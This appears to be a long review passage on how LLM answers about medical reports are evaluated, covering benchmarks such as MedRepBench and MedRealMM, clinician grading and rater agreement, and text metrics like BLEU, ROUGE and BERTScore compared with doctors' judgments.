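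Outsiders can't yet check whether a similarity of 0.8 is a good threshold, because the version of August 25, 2026 doesn't include the evidence that could settle the question. Xiang and colleagues say they will publish the agreement among their LLM judges, and comparisons of the physicians' verdicts with both the judges and the automatic scores. They also plan to release the annotation guidelines, details of the physicians' backgrounds and blinding, and the dataset.

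### What happened when the safety instructions were removed

By default, Xiang and colleagues instructed the models to describe findings and next steps without giving a definite diagnosis or a treatment plan. They also tested GPT-5.1 without that instruction and compared the results.

| Measure | With safety instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problem recall | 0.527 | 0.825 |
| Priority accuracy | 0.719 | 0.812 |
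| Department accuracy | 0.844 | 0.894 |
| Timing accuracy | 0.915 | 0.881 |
| Difference in card count (absolute) | 0.447 | 0.329 |

Only timing accuracy got worse, partly because it is calculated only over matched issues. The share of all reference issues with the right timing rose from about 48% to about 73%. A developer relying on these measures would conclude that the safety instructions did harm.

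The text of the cards suggests otherwise. One report described a lung nodule, a slightly raised level of CEA (a blood marker that some cancers increase) and a family history. Without the instructions, GPT-5.1 wrote "highly suspicious early-stage lung cancer" and directed the patient towards staging and treatment. With the instructions, it listed the same findings, wrote that they were not enough for a diagnosis, and recommended follow-up imaging and a specialist. The version without instructions also scored lower for safety and relevance. The scores come from LLM judges whose agreement with physicians has not yet been published, so the scores cannot show how often patients would receive an unjustified diagnosis.

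Part of the gain in recall probably comes from wording. The physicians' summaries sometimes name a diagnosis, which is not allowed in the cards. For the anaemic man, the reference issue might be "iron deficiency anaemia", while a model that follows the rule writes "low haemoglobin with very low ferritin". Both describe the same problem, but if their similarity fell below 0.8, as it might, the program would count an omission. A model allowed to name the condition gets the match without identifying any more problems.

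The card counts give a rough idea of the size of this effect. With the instructions, GPT-5.1 wrote 0.45 fewer cards per report than the physicians, and without them it came within 0.33 of the physicians' count. Removing the instructions therefore added at most about 0.8 cards per report. With 6.1 reference issues per report, the recall gain of 0.298 means about 1.8 extra matches, so at least one of them must have come from a card that GPT-5.1 reworded or replaced rather than added. The counts don't show whether it was reworded or replaced.

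Xiang and colleagues recognise the problem and describe a second analysis that translates diagnostic labels into the findings behind them before matching. They have not yet released its detailed rules. Its results would show how many issues the safety instructions actually cause the model to miss. For now, 0.527 is a poor estimate of how much GPT-5.1 noticed, and the rise to 0.825 is not a reason to remove the instructions.

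### Discussing a radiology report over several turns

*Rethinking Patient Education as Multi-turn Multi-modal Interaction* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedImageEdu, a benchmark in which a model discusses a radiology report with a patient, who can ask questions, over several turns. It contains 150 cases with report text and images, 100 derived from Eurorad, a collection of peer-reviewed teaching cases, and 50 from two collections of chest X-rays and their reports.

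Another language model plays the patient, following a hidden profile that sets education, health literacy and mood. The model under test plans what to cover, explains it, answers questions and asks the patient to repeat the main points in their own words. It can also use a drawing tool to mark a finding on the scan. The conversation ends once the model under test has covered everything it planned and the patient has no more questions.

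Yao and colleagues excluded cases whose main question concerned diagnosis or treatment. If the simulated patient asks about a treatment decision, the model is supposed to decline and return to the report. Their safety score rewards declining and staying close to the report, so it does not measure whether a model would give safe advice on treatment.

GPT-5.1 had the best overall score of the 13 models, at 0.840 out of 1. It scored 0.874 for conducting the consultation and 0.790 for language, but only 0.652 for safety and scope. The other 12 models also scored lower on safety than on language. Some models wrote fluent explanations but could not point to the right part of the scan. The smallest one scored 0.629 for its final answers with images and 0.085 for its drawing instructions.

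The models scored lowest with angry patients, averaging 2.56 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.24 for anxious patients and 3.23 for confused ones. Low education and low health literacy did not lower the scores, perhaps because the models already simplify well. All these patients were simulated, and real people may be confused or angry in ways the simulator does not reproduce.

The check of the LLM judge was more informative than the one in MedRepBench because it also measured how well experts agree with each other. Two radiologists compared pairs of outputs from 50 cases and chose the better one on each quality. The judge agreed with the radiologists somewhat less (kappa 0.584) than they agreed with each other (0.708). Choosing the better of two outputs is a different task from giving a score, so the 0.584 does not show that this judge is worse than DeepSeek-R1, which had 0.82.

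### Real patients' questions and smaller sets

*MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a real consultation about a report. It uses online consultations from JD Health, a large Chinese internet hospital, in which the patient had uploaded a medical image. Language models and trained reviewers removed identifying details from the text and images. Each conversation stops at a point where the images mattered and the doctor had to give a substantial reply, and the model under test writes that reply.

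The 5,620 cases include photographs of laboratory reports, ultrasound printouts and scans, but also prescriptions and skin conditions, so the overall score measures more than advice on reports. Each case has its own list of criteria, with points for good actions and penalties for unsafe or unsupported ones. A language model drafted the lists and physicians revised them.

The best of the 19 models scored about 50 out of 100, below the doctors' original replies. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 met more positive criteria than the doctors but received more penalties. The leading models scored 14 to 20 points lower without the images.

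The margin between models and doctors is less certain than it appears from the ranking. The criteria were based on the doctors' replies, which may favour the doctors, although physicians removed items too specific to those replies. The criteria may also favour Claude, because Claude Opus 4.7 drafted them. The scoring also includes a length limit, so a long answer could lose points even if its medical advice was sound.

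On a separate sample of 200 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 50.66, practically the same as the original replies from busy online doctors (50.33). Physicians with ample time and reference materials scored 60.07, so the original replies are a lower standard for comparison.

Synthetic records avoid the privacy problem and come with known right answers. For *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Cheon (2026) wrote 120 Korean questions about five invented check-up histories. Each question combined several requests, such as explaining a blood pressure trend and suggesting lifestyle changes. A system that passed the requests to several specialised programs averaged 1.80 out of 2, against 1.70 for one that used a single program. Both averages were close to full marks, but critical failures occurred in 13.3% of the first system's answers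 and 15.0% of the second's.

Other teams have used smaller sets of real reports. Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, gave three models 100 blood count reports from patients with blood disorders at one hospital. The review *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (2026) describes a test of five models on 120 real urine reports from people with kidney disease. Complete reports revealed difficulties with instruments and report layout that had not appeared with isolated questions.

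*Clinically grounded multi-agent artificial intelligence for preventive health management* (2026) presents G-Health, a system trained partly on real check-up reports from several centres. In a blinded comparison, 79 medically trained assessors consistently preferred G-Health's reports to those of three other language models and 12 senior physicians. This preference does not establish that G-Health's reports included everything important.

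### What fixed fields leave out of a consultation

Fixed fields make some errors easy to count. In the anaemic man's case, a correct card would name the issue, mark it as high priority and list a prompt referral to gastroenterology. Answer C recommends only iron tablets, so its department field would be blank, and a program could detect that in any number of models without a clinician reading each answer. Separate fields also show whether a model missed the problem or chose the wrong department or timing.

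But the fields cannot represent conditional advice. A model that wrongly made the man's specialist visit depend on a positive stool test could fill in the same issue, priority, department and timing as a correct one. Only the explanation would differ, and the program that compares fields does not score it. C2A also forbids treatment plans, so the card cannot include the instruction to start iron tablets, which is half of the reference answer.

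A set of cards also doesn't let the model ask for missing facts, such as details of a young woman's periods or diet. In the consultations that Zhou and colleagues collected, doctors most clearly outperformed models when the right reply was to ask for more of the patient's history. The doctors scored about 70 at that stage, and every model scored below 50.

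## Studies in which clinicians grade the answers

A clinician who reads a whole answer can catch faults that can't be recorded in fixed fields, such as a wrong condition attached to a referral. But the score then depends on the clinician and the criteria in the rating scale, and two specialists often give the same answer different marks.

### How expert grading works

In most grading studies, researchers give every model the same cases, remove the models' names and ask two or more specialists to score the answers independently. The researchers then measure how closely the scores agree, and settle large differences through discussion or by asking another expert.

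Blinding, or removing the systems' names, keeps a rater's opinion of a company out of the score, but it may not fully hide which system wrote an answer. In the 100-case laboratory study by Ulutaş and Pekmezci, the raters saw answers labelled "System A", "System B" and "System C", without each platform's usual formatting. ChatGPT's median answer had 620 words and Gemini's had 780, so a rater might still have learned to tell them apart by length.

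The order in which raters see the answers can also affect their grades. *Expert evaluation of GPT-4o and Gemini responses to patient questions*, a study about surgery on the neck arteries, put each model's answers in a separate booklet and handed out the second at least a week after the first. The gap helps raters forget the first booklet, but one bad answer could lower their opinion of the other answers in the same booklet. *A comparative analysis of large language models*, a study of information about mouth cancer, used random order, which reduces that risk.

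The neck-artery study had four raters, all surgeons at one institution, and the mouth cancer study had 31 doctors from three specialties. Raters often practise on a few shared cases first to agree on what each mark means. Ulutaş and Pekmezci's two raters practised on ten cases. Only three of the 31 raters in the mouth cancer study took part in a practice session, one from each specialty.

Some rating scales describe each level in only a word or two. The neck-artery surgeons chose between "very poor", "poor", "fair", "good" and "excellent". Ulutaş and Pekmezci described all six levels of their scale more fully. A 4 means essentially correct, with omissions unlikely to harm the patient, and a 3 means partly correct, with critical omissions. A rater choosing between a 3 and a 4 has to decide whether the missing referral in answer C is critical, which choosing between "fair" and "good" doesn't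 require.

It also helps to give separate scores. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* did this for accuracy and completeness, so an answer like C could get full marks for accuracy and a low mark for completeness. Adding scores together hides this difference. Ulutaş and Pekmezci gave 1 to 6 points each for diagnosis, interpretation, management and safety. If answer C earned 6, 6, 3 and 3, it would still total 18 out of 24.

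Graders may find it harder to agree on how useful an answer is than on its other qualities. In *Assessing the Quality of Teleconsultations in a Store-And-Forward Telemedicine Network*, a panel scored nine cases in which doctors had sought written advice from colleagues. The panel members agreed less about the advice's value to the patient than about the quality of the consultation process.

For scores on a scale, researchers usually report agreement as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers:

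ICC = variance between answers ÷ (variance between answers + variance between raters + leftover variance)

An ICC of 1 means complete agreement, and a value near or below zero means the scores give almost no information about which answers are better. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the answers being graded. If they are all about equally good, the variance between them is small and the ICC can be low even when raters rarely differ by more than a point.

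### Treatment advice from 20 MRI reports

*A pilot study on the efficacy of GPT-4* (Truhn, Weber and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4's treatment advice based on real radiology reports. A radiologist chose ten knee and ten shoulder MRI reports from a two-month period at one German hospital. GPT-4 translated each report into English and received the patient's age and sex. It then gave treatment advice. The researchers told it that this advice was not specific enough and asked it to set priorities, and it gave advice a second time.

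Two orthopaedic surgeons separately scored the advice from 1 to 5 for overall quality, scientific and clinical basis, and usefulness. They then met and discussed every difference until they agreed, and the researchers kept only the agreed scores.

The surgeons rated the overall quality as good or better for both joints, although "good" was the middle of the five levels. The study's list of cases marks the advice as problematic for nine of the 20 patients, seven of whom had knee conditions. The lowest-rated advice was for a 75-year-old man with an infected knee, an emergency that can destroy the joint or kill. GPT-4 suggested blood tests and antibiotics but did not tell him to seek treatment immediately. It also recommended resurfacing the cartilage, which surgeons must not do in an infected joint.

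For a man who had dislocated his knee, GPT-4 failed to mention possible damage to the artery behind the joint, which occurs in about 10% of such injuries. Truhn and colleagues found no invented facts in any of the answers, so checking only for false statements would have missed the most serious faults.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because much newer models have replaced GPT-4. Later studies have compared several models, hidden the models' names from the raters, and reported how closely the raters agreed.

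### The 100-case laboratory study

Ulutaş and Pekmezci's study of September 2026 is the clearest example of the newer design. Before scoring began, two specialists wrote a template for each case, listing the correct conclusion and the range of acceptable investigations and treatments. The two raters had to discuss any scores that differed by two points or more, and any disagreement over the diagnosis or whether an answer was unsafe. A third expert decided the cases they could not settle.

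| Model | Diagnosis | Interpretation | Management | Safety | Total (4–24) | Unsafe answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 22.5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 21.1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.8 | 5.2 | 20.6 | 5 |

Every model scored lowest on management, the category closest to advice. The raters also agreed slightly less on management (ICC 0.84) than on diagnosis (0.87). In *A two-stage workflow for vitiligo diagnosis*, three specialists graded reports on 30 skin cases and likewise agreed less on treatment (ICC 0.71) than on diagnosis (0.80). Both gaps are too small to prove much on their own.

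Small differences in the totals deserve caution. DeepSeek's four averages add up to 20.1, but its reported total is 20.6. Ulutaş and Pekmezci attribute such mismatches to rounding, but rounding could explain at most about 0.25 of this gap. The rest of the gap is about half the reported difference between Gemini and DeepSeek.

An answer was counted as unsafe only if it made at least one recommendation that was clearly unsafe or clearly against guidelines. Ulutaş and Pekmezci warn that other answers may still leave something out or delay urgent care. Answer C might not be counted as unsafe, since its only recommendation, iron tablets, is correct.

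The raters' kappa for unsafe answers was 0.78. If each rater flagged 11 of the 300 answers, the number in the final count, that kappa means they disagreed on about five. The models' counts differ by only one to three answers, so how the raters settled those disagreements could have changed the ranking.

The test is also less like a consultation than its title suggests. All the cases came from one textbook, which may have been in the models' training data, and only 32 were from its laboratory medicine section. The others covered tissue samples, blood disorders and infections.

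The genetic counselling study came closer to a patient's situation. Four models received the clinical data and test reports of people with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, and one of their tasks was to give counselling advice. Six counsellors, each with more than 20 years' experience, trained for a day and reached an ICC of 0.92 on ten practice cases, an excellent level of agreement. Raters may agree less over a longer set of cases, however.

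### Patients' questions and simplified reports

Other researchers have used laboratory questions posted online. Girton and colleagues, whose work Ulutaş and Pekmezci summarise, compared ChatGPT's answers to questions on social media with those of medical professionals. The evaluators often preferred ChatGPT's answers for their perceived quality and completeness. An earlier study by He and colleagues found GPT-4's answers more accurate and safer than those of fellow patients on Yahoo! Answers, but patients' answers are a low standard. Both results are relative, so the answers rated better can still be unsafe.

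Comparing a model with specialists is a more demanding test. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* used 50 real questions about radiotherapy, and its graders assessed clinicians' answers alongside the model's. They considered 40 of the model's answers (80%) at least acceptable. The model equalled or beat the average clinician on 27 questions but did worse than all three clinicians on nine. The study could not have identified those nine by grading only the model's answers.

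A 2026 project at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid used experts to write texts rather than grade answers. Specialists in accessible writing produced three plain-language versions of each of 50 medical reports, according to Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026). The researchers used the 150 texts to train and test small language models from four families. They measured readability, factual consistency and similarity in meaning, among other things.

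All four model families left out clinical details that patients needed, invented or altered facts, and wrote disjointed text. The writers were experts in clear language, so their versions are a good standard for readability but a weaker one for deciding which clinical details a patient can safely do without. The task was also to explain rather than to advise.

### How far graders differ

He, Bhasuran and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data*, found that the choice of rater can change a result completely. They gave GPT-4o real patients' de-identified laboratory results, diagnoses and medication, and had it write questions for the patients to ask their doctors. Grading these questions takes similar knowledge to grading consultation answers.

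Three family physicians rated the same 60 questions, and all three considered every question clearly phrased. One judged 100% of the questions clinically valid, another 98%, and the third only 61%. At least 98% of the questions would pass by majority vote, but at most 61% would pass if all three physicians had to approve.

The two lenient physicians agreed on 98% of the questions, but their kappa is 0. One of them approved every question, so the agreement expected by chance is also 98%. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that they could recognise a bad question.

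The physicians also rated questions from 1 to 5 for importance to the patient's health, likelihood of coming up in primary care, and their own willingness to answer. Over two rounds, the ICCs for all three physicians ranged from −0.30 to 0.30. Without the strictest physician, they ranged from −0.29 to 0.56, and every confidence interval included zero, so that physician accounted for only part of the poor agreement.

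### The same difficulty with human specialists' comments

Experts had trouble grading advice on laboratory results long before chatbots existed. In many laboratories, a senior staff member advises the doctor by adding a short interpretative comment to an abnormal report. Quality-assessment schemes send one set of results to many specialists and have a panel judge their comments.

*Interpretation in Clinical Biochemistry* (Challand and Osypiw, 2004) describes the first case of a British scheme. The case, sent out in 1997, gave urine and blood results for a 21-year-old woman on a maternity ward, and the organisers expected a clear consensus. Of the 24 specialists who replied, six would have made no comment. Eleven comments mentioned protein in the urine, six described her kidney function as normal for pregnancy, and one described it as borderline. None matched the comment from the organisers,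 who asked whether she was drinking enough water. Later cases seldom produced a consensus either, and each drew some comments that seemed inappropriate or wrong.

Studies in other countries found similar results. Lim, Sikaris and colleagues (2004), in *Quality Assessment of Interpretative Commenting in Clinical Chemistry*, reviewed ten cases from an Australasian scheme. The expert panel accepted most comments but considered many inappropriate or misleading, and a few dangerous. Huang, Wang and colleagues, in *Quality assessment of interpretative commenting and competency comparison of comment providers*, describe a Chinese exercise with 1,472 participants, in which scores on a single case ranged from −2 to 14.

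In *Quality of interpretative commenting on common clinical chemistry results*, Vasikaran, Lai and colleagues (2009) also measured how well the graders agreed. Two assessors scored 75 comments from laboratory specialists in Asia and Africa on a scale from 0 to 4. They gave identical scores to 35 comments (47%) and differed by one point on the other 40. Each assessor gave the higher score in 20 of those 40 cases, so the differences could not be explained by one assessor being stricter overall.

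In one case, a man with heart disease was taking medication to lower his cholesterol. His LDL cholesterol, the kind that treatment aims to reduce, was 2.9 mmol/L, which was within the laboratory's reference interval but above the treatment target of 2.6. Four of the 13 specialists who replied wrote that he had reached his target, and one of those four suggested trying to stop the medication. Specialists can therefore miss the difference between a reference interval and a decision limit, as models might.

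### Strict raters

Raters can agree on which answers are better and still use different parts of the scale. If one rater gives three answers 5, 4 and 3, and another gives them 4, 3 and 2, their rankings are identical, but the ICC is only 0.67 because it counts the constant one-point difference as disagreement. In *Novel study design to assess the utility of the copd assessment test*, assessors from three countries scored recorded consultations. Their scores differed considerably, but they generally ranked the consultations alike.

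Studies can account for strict or lenient raters by having every rater grade every model and comparing the models within each rater's scores. He, Bhasuran and colleagues did this when comparing GPT-4o with Meta's LLaMA 3.2. All three physicians, strict or lenient, gave LLaMA the higher average on all three 1-to-5 scales. Researchers can also identify unusually strict or lenient raters before the main scoring by having all raters grade the same test cases.

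Comparing grades within each rater does not help with an absolute question, such as what share of answers is safe. Dropping the strictest rater does not solve this either, because that rater may have been the one who noticed the danger. Challand and Li, who reviewed the British and Australian schemes, point out that an expert with an extreme minority opinion is not necessarily wrong.

### Real clinical disagreement

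Specialists also disagree about the medical questions themselves. In Mitsuyama, Tatekawa and colleagues' *Comparative analysis of GPT-4-based ChatGPT's diagnostic performance with radiologists* (2024), five radiologists read the same written findings from 150 brain tumour scans and named the most likely diagnosis. Kappa between pairs of radiologists was only 0.36 to 0.49. Differences in strictness or a vague grading scale can't explain this disagreement, because the radiologists weren't grading answers.

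In that study, laboratory examination of the removed tumour showed who was right. Advice can rarely be checked this way. For example, referring the anaemic man is correct even if the endoscopy finds nothing. Challand and Li reject the patient's outcome as a standard for similar reasons, since the specialist could not have known the outcome and it may turn out to be a rare cause of common results.

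Adding raters doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. Challand and Li discuss an estimate that 16 assessors would give a consistent verdict in 95% of cases, but object that it treats all differences as random. If half of all specialists would answer yes and half no, a larger panel only measures the split more precisely, and the average answer, "maybe", satisfies neither half. Challand and Li also suspect that specialised centres and general hospitals recommend different numbers of follow-up tests, so the result may depend on where the raters work.

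A better remedy is to decide in advance which answers are acceptable, as Ulutaş and Pekmezci did with their templates. If experts still disagree, a study can report how they split instead of an average.

### Vague scales

Raters may also judge different things under the same criterion. *Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability* recorded assessors thinking aloud while they graded students. When judging communication, one assessor wanted a student to be more concise, while another praised the same student as very clear.

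The scales that He, Bhasuran and colleagues used had a related problem. "Clinical appropriateness" meant how likely a patient was to ask the question in primary care, not whether it made medical sense. The strictest physician gave LLaMA's questions a higher average score for appropriateness than GPT-4o's, but considered 43% of LLaMA's questions clinically valid, compared with 61% of GPT-4o's. He, Bhasuran and colleagues concluded that raters needed clearer guidelines.

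The remedy is to describe each level by its consequence for the patient. Vasikaran, Sikaris and colleagues (2016), in *Assuring the quality of interpretative comments in clinical chemistry*, proposed such a scale for human comments. A panel of four to seven people would first agree on a model comment and then use these levels:

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Optimal | Same interpretation as the panel's, leading to the best diagnosis or follow-up |
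| 4 | Good | Similar interpretation, leading to the best or an acceptable diagnosis or follow-up |
| 3 | Neutral | Different interpretation that may not help but does no harm |
| 2 | Unsatisfactory | Different interpretation, leading to inadequate diagnosis or follow-up |
| 1 | Poor | Different interpretation, leading to a major diagnostic error or inappropriate follow-up |

This scale would separate answer B, which deserves a 4 or 5, from answers A and C. But one rater could give answer C a 2 because its follow-up is inadequate, and another could give it a 1 because a missed cancer is a major diagnostic error. An answer that followed newer guidance than the panel's might get only a 4, even if it was better than the model comment.

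The schemes also differed in what they scored. Challand and Osypiw's scheme at first split comments into parts and scored each one, but the organisers later switched to scoring whole comments because the splitting was subjective. One bad suggestion could then ruin an otherwise good comment, and raters had to decide how much it should count. Tone also affected the marks, with firm diagnoses tending to score lower than tentative ones.

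### What small samples and agreed scores hide

Truhn and colleagues' 20 reports were enough to find a dangerous answer but not to estimate how common such answers are. One dangerous answer in 20 is a rate of 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 25%. The absence of invented facts is equally weak evidence, because a model that invented something in 14% of its answers would still have about a 5% chance of producing 20 without any. The radiologist picked the reports for variety and excluded scans that conflicted with other records, so the sample does not represent the hospital's usual patients.

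A hundred cases are still too few to compare rates of unsafe advice. ChatGPT's rate was 2% (confidence interval 0.2% to 7.0%) and DeepSeek's was 5% (1.6% to 11.3%). If the true rates were 2% and 5%, and the models' errors were unrelated, a study would need about 600 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Consensus scores hide how much the raters disagreed. If two surgeons start at 1 and 5 and settle on 3, the record is the same as if both had chosen 3 from the start. The final score may also reflect which of them argued more forcefully. Publishing the original scores would solve this. *Authoritative Textbook-Augmented Large Language Models for High-Altitude Public Health Medical Education* offers a partial alternative. Two panels of eight experts from different hospitals each agreed on a score, so the researchers could compare the panels but not the members within them.

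High marks also don't show that advice changes a patient's care. Vasikaran, Sikaris and colleagues cite a study in which the share of thyroid patients on too low a dose fell by 22% after a laboratory began adding comments to their results. But Mallorie, James and colleagues found in *Adding interpretative comments to results of thyroid function tests* that such comments did not improve the management of patients taking thyroid hormone.

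## Automatic text metrics compared with clinicians' judgments

Clinicians are slow and expensive graders, and they often disagree. A program can score thousands of answers in seconds by comparing them with reference answers, but the scores are only useful if clinicians also consider the high-scoring answers good. Researchers test this through meta-evaluation, in which the program and clinicians score the same texts and the researchers measure how well the scores match.

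### How BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore work

Researchers outside medicine devised BLEU to score machine translation and ROUGE to score automatic summaries. Both are overlap metrics that count shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. For example, "Start iron tablets" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams and one 3-gram.

BLEU takes four steps:

1. List the n-grams in the model's answer, usually for every length from one to four words.
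2. For each length, calculate the share that also occur in the reference. This is a form of precision. A repeated n-gram earns credit only as many times as it occurs in the reference.
3. Take the geometric mean of these shares, so that a zero at any length makes the whole score zero.
4. If the answer is shorter than the reference, multiply by a brevity penalty. For an answer of *c* words and a reference of *r* words, the penalty is e to the power (1 − *r*/*c*).

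ROUGE began as a measure of recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that appear in the answer, but researchers often report it as an F1 score. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of consecutive words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

BERTScore compares words by meaning instead of requiring exact matches. The language model BERT converts each word into an embedding that also reflects the words around it. BERTScore then pairs each word in the reference with the most similar word in the answer and averages the similarities to get recall. Pairing each word in the answer with the most similar word in the reference gives precision, and F1 combines the two. Xiang and colleagues used the same principle to match whole issues in check-up reports.

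The review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* notes that "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung" could score well on BERTScore even if BLEU is low. It also warns that a plausible but incorrect statement may get a high BERTScore.

### The anaemia answers, scored by shared words

The reference answer for the 62-year-old man has 13 words: "Iron deficiency anaemia. Refer for endoscopy to look for bleeding. Start iron tablets." The ROUGE-1 F1 score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. The table also gives BLEU, but only for 1-grams and 2-grams, because the texts are short.

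| Answer | Words | Shared words | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU | Clinical verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (rules out endoscopy) | 16 | 13 | 26/29 ≈ 0.90 | 0.77 | Dangerous |
| C (iron tablets only) | 6 | 6 | 12/19 ≈ 0.63 | 0.28 | Incomplete |
| B (camera test and supplements) | 22 | 2 | 4/35 ≈ 0.11 | 0 | Correct |

Both metrics score answer A above answer B, the reverse of the clinical order. Answer A contains every word of the reference, and its "no need to" adds only three words. Answer B shares only "iron" and "to" with the reference. BERTScore would probably give answer B more credit, since "supplements" is close in meaning to "tablets", but answer A would still have a near-perfect match for every word in the reference.

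Overlap metrics also don't measure how much an error matters. Changing "Start iron tablets" to "Begin iron tablets" makes no difference to the patient, but changing it to "Stop iron tablets" could harm him. Each change replaces one word in 13, so both versions score 12/13, or 0.92.

Metrics that compare wording can penalise a correct value and barely penalise a serious error. A haemoglobin of 104 g/L is the same as 10.4 g/dL, but neither the number nor the unit matches as text. A ferritin of 8 and a ferritin of 80 differ by one word, as do "within two weeks" and "within two years", so a wrong value or a dangerous delay lowers the score very little.

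Answer C lost marks for its omission only because the missing sentence makes up more than half of the reference. If the reference had 100 words, an answer that copied all of it except "refer for endoscopy" would score 0.98.

Valid alternatives to the reference answer can get the lowest scores. "Have a stool test and a coeliac blood test, then see a specialist" follows current British advice but scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference. Adding a second reference answer would help with this alternative, but not with others that the references don't include.

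### Patients' laboratory questions in 2024

*Quality of Answers of Generative Large Language Models Versus Peer Users* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2024) applied these metrics to answers to patients' questions about laboratory results. The models it tested are long out of date, but the study is still useful because text metrics, a language model and medical experts were all used to score the same answers.

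The team started with 12,975 questions from the website Yahoo! Answers that mentioned a laboratory test. They used classifiers to find the ones about interpreting results, then worked with primary care physicians to choose 53 clear questions that each involved several tests. Triglycerides appeared in 18 of them and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, in 16. Five models answered every question: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Meta's LLaMA 2, and two smaller open models, MedAlpaca and ORCA_mini.

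He and colleagues used each model's answers in turn as the reference, and then the highest-rated answers from Yahoo users, rather than having clinicians write reference answers. They calculated BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and METEOR, an overlap metric that also matches word stems and synonyms. With GPT-4's answers as the reference, GPT-3.5 scored highest on every metric. LLaMA 2 came next on most of them, and the Yahoo users came last.

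These scores measure similarity to GPT-4's answers rather than quality. They also depend heavily on length. The Yahoo answers averaged 90 words and GPT-4's averaged 333. At those lengths, ROUGE-1 F1 cannot exceed 0.43, even if every word of the shorter answer appears in the longer one.

For the model-based ratings, GPT-4 judged whether each model's answer was better than the Yahoo answer. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won.

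| Model | Average words | Relevance | Correctness | Helpfulness | Less harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca | 124 | 50.9 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| ORCA_mini | 156 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| LLaMA 2 | 212 | 82.3 | 80.3 | 86.2 | 70.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 340 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 | 96.0 |
| GPT-4 | 333 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |

Finally, four primary care clinicians and a researcher with a medical degree rated the answers to seven of the questions from 1 to 5 on four similar qualities. They rated GPT-4 best on all four, and 32 of their 35 ratings of its accuracy were "high" or "very high". The intraclass correlations were between 0.57 and 0.63, which He and colleagues considered high. But these figures are for the average of five raters, and the equivalent for a single rater is about 0.21 to 0.26, so one clinician's ratings would have been unreliable.

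All three methods put GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 near the top and the Yahoo answers near the bottom, but they differed on the details. LLaMA 2 and ORCA_mini produced similar text, yet GPT-4 rated ORCA_mini less harmful than the Yahoo answer 84.3% of the time, compared with 70.5% for LLaMA 2. One expert, however, thought ORCA_mini's recommendations were "too aggressive" in a couple of cases.

GPT-4 also rated its own answers best almost every time, while an expert found them wordy and sometimes irrelevant. The Yahoo answers were easy to beat because some were a single sentence telling the person to see a doctor. He et al. still found serious mistakes in the models' answers, such as describing a critically low iron level as merely abnormal.

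The study cannot show whether any text metric correlates with expert ratings across individual answers. Testing this would require good reference answers, many more expert ratings and a direct calculation of the correlation.

### Text metrics and doctors' ratings of advice

Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues (2025) made that calculation in *MORQA* for answers to patients' questions about skin conditions, wounds and general health. The questions are not about diagnostic reports, but many of the answers are free-text advice, so this is the closest test so far of text metrics on consultation answers. Most questions in the skin and wound sets had at least two reference answers from doctors. Practising doctors rated the models' answers to these questions in English, and were free to disagree with the references.

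The table gives Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same texts. It is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relationship. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.04 means the metric ordered 52% of pairs as the doctors did, and a tau of 0.40 means it ordered 70% of them that way.

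| English questions | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | Best LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Wounds | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| General health | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

ROUGE-1 was almost useless for the skin and wound questions. BERTScore did better, and on the general health questions it came close to the best LLM judge. It matched the LLM judges on some of the Chinese questions, with a tau of 0.34 for skin conditions and 0.31 for online consultations. Yim and colleagues think this is because the Chinese answers were shorter. The Chinese rater also scored consistency with the reference answers, which is closer to what BERTScore measures.

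In another test, Yim and colleagues treated one doctor's answer to each wound question as a model's and compared it with two other doctors' answers. In English, the doctors' average ROUGE-L was 0.44, slightly below GPT-4o's 0.45. Yet doctors accepted 97.5% of each other's answers and scored GPT-4o's answers 0.86 out of 1. In Chinese, GPT-4o's ROUGE-L was more than twice the doctors' (0.50 against 0.23), but its human score was only 0.66.

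The comparison slightly favours GPT-4o, because its answers were scored against three references and the doctors' against two. This difference could explain the small gap in English but probably not the large one in Chinese. A developer looking only at ROUGE-L would have preferred GPT-4o's answers to the doctors' in both languages.

### Comparing findings in radiology reports

Researchers who generate radiology reports from images faced the same problem, so they built clinical-content metrics, which compare the findings in a generated report with those in the radiologist's original. Most of this work concerns chest X-rays.

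The simplest approach compares labels assigned by CheXbert, a language model that marks which of 14 observations, such as fluid around the lungs, are present in each report. An F1 score measures how well the labels match. Two reports can therefore match perfectly while disagreeing about the size or side of a finding, and anything outside the 14 labels does not affect the score.

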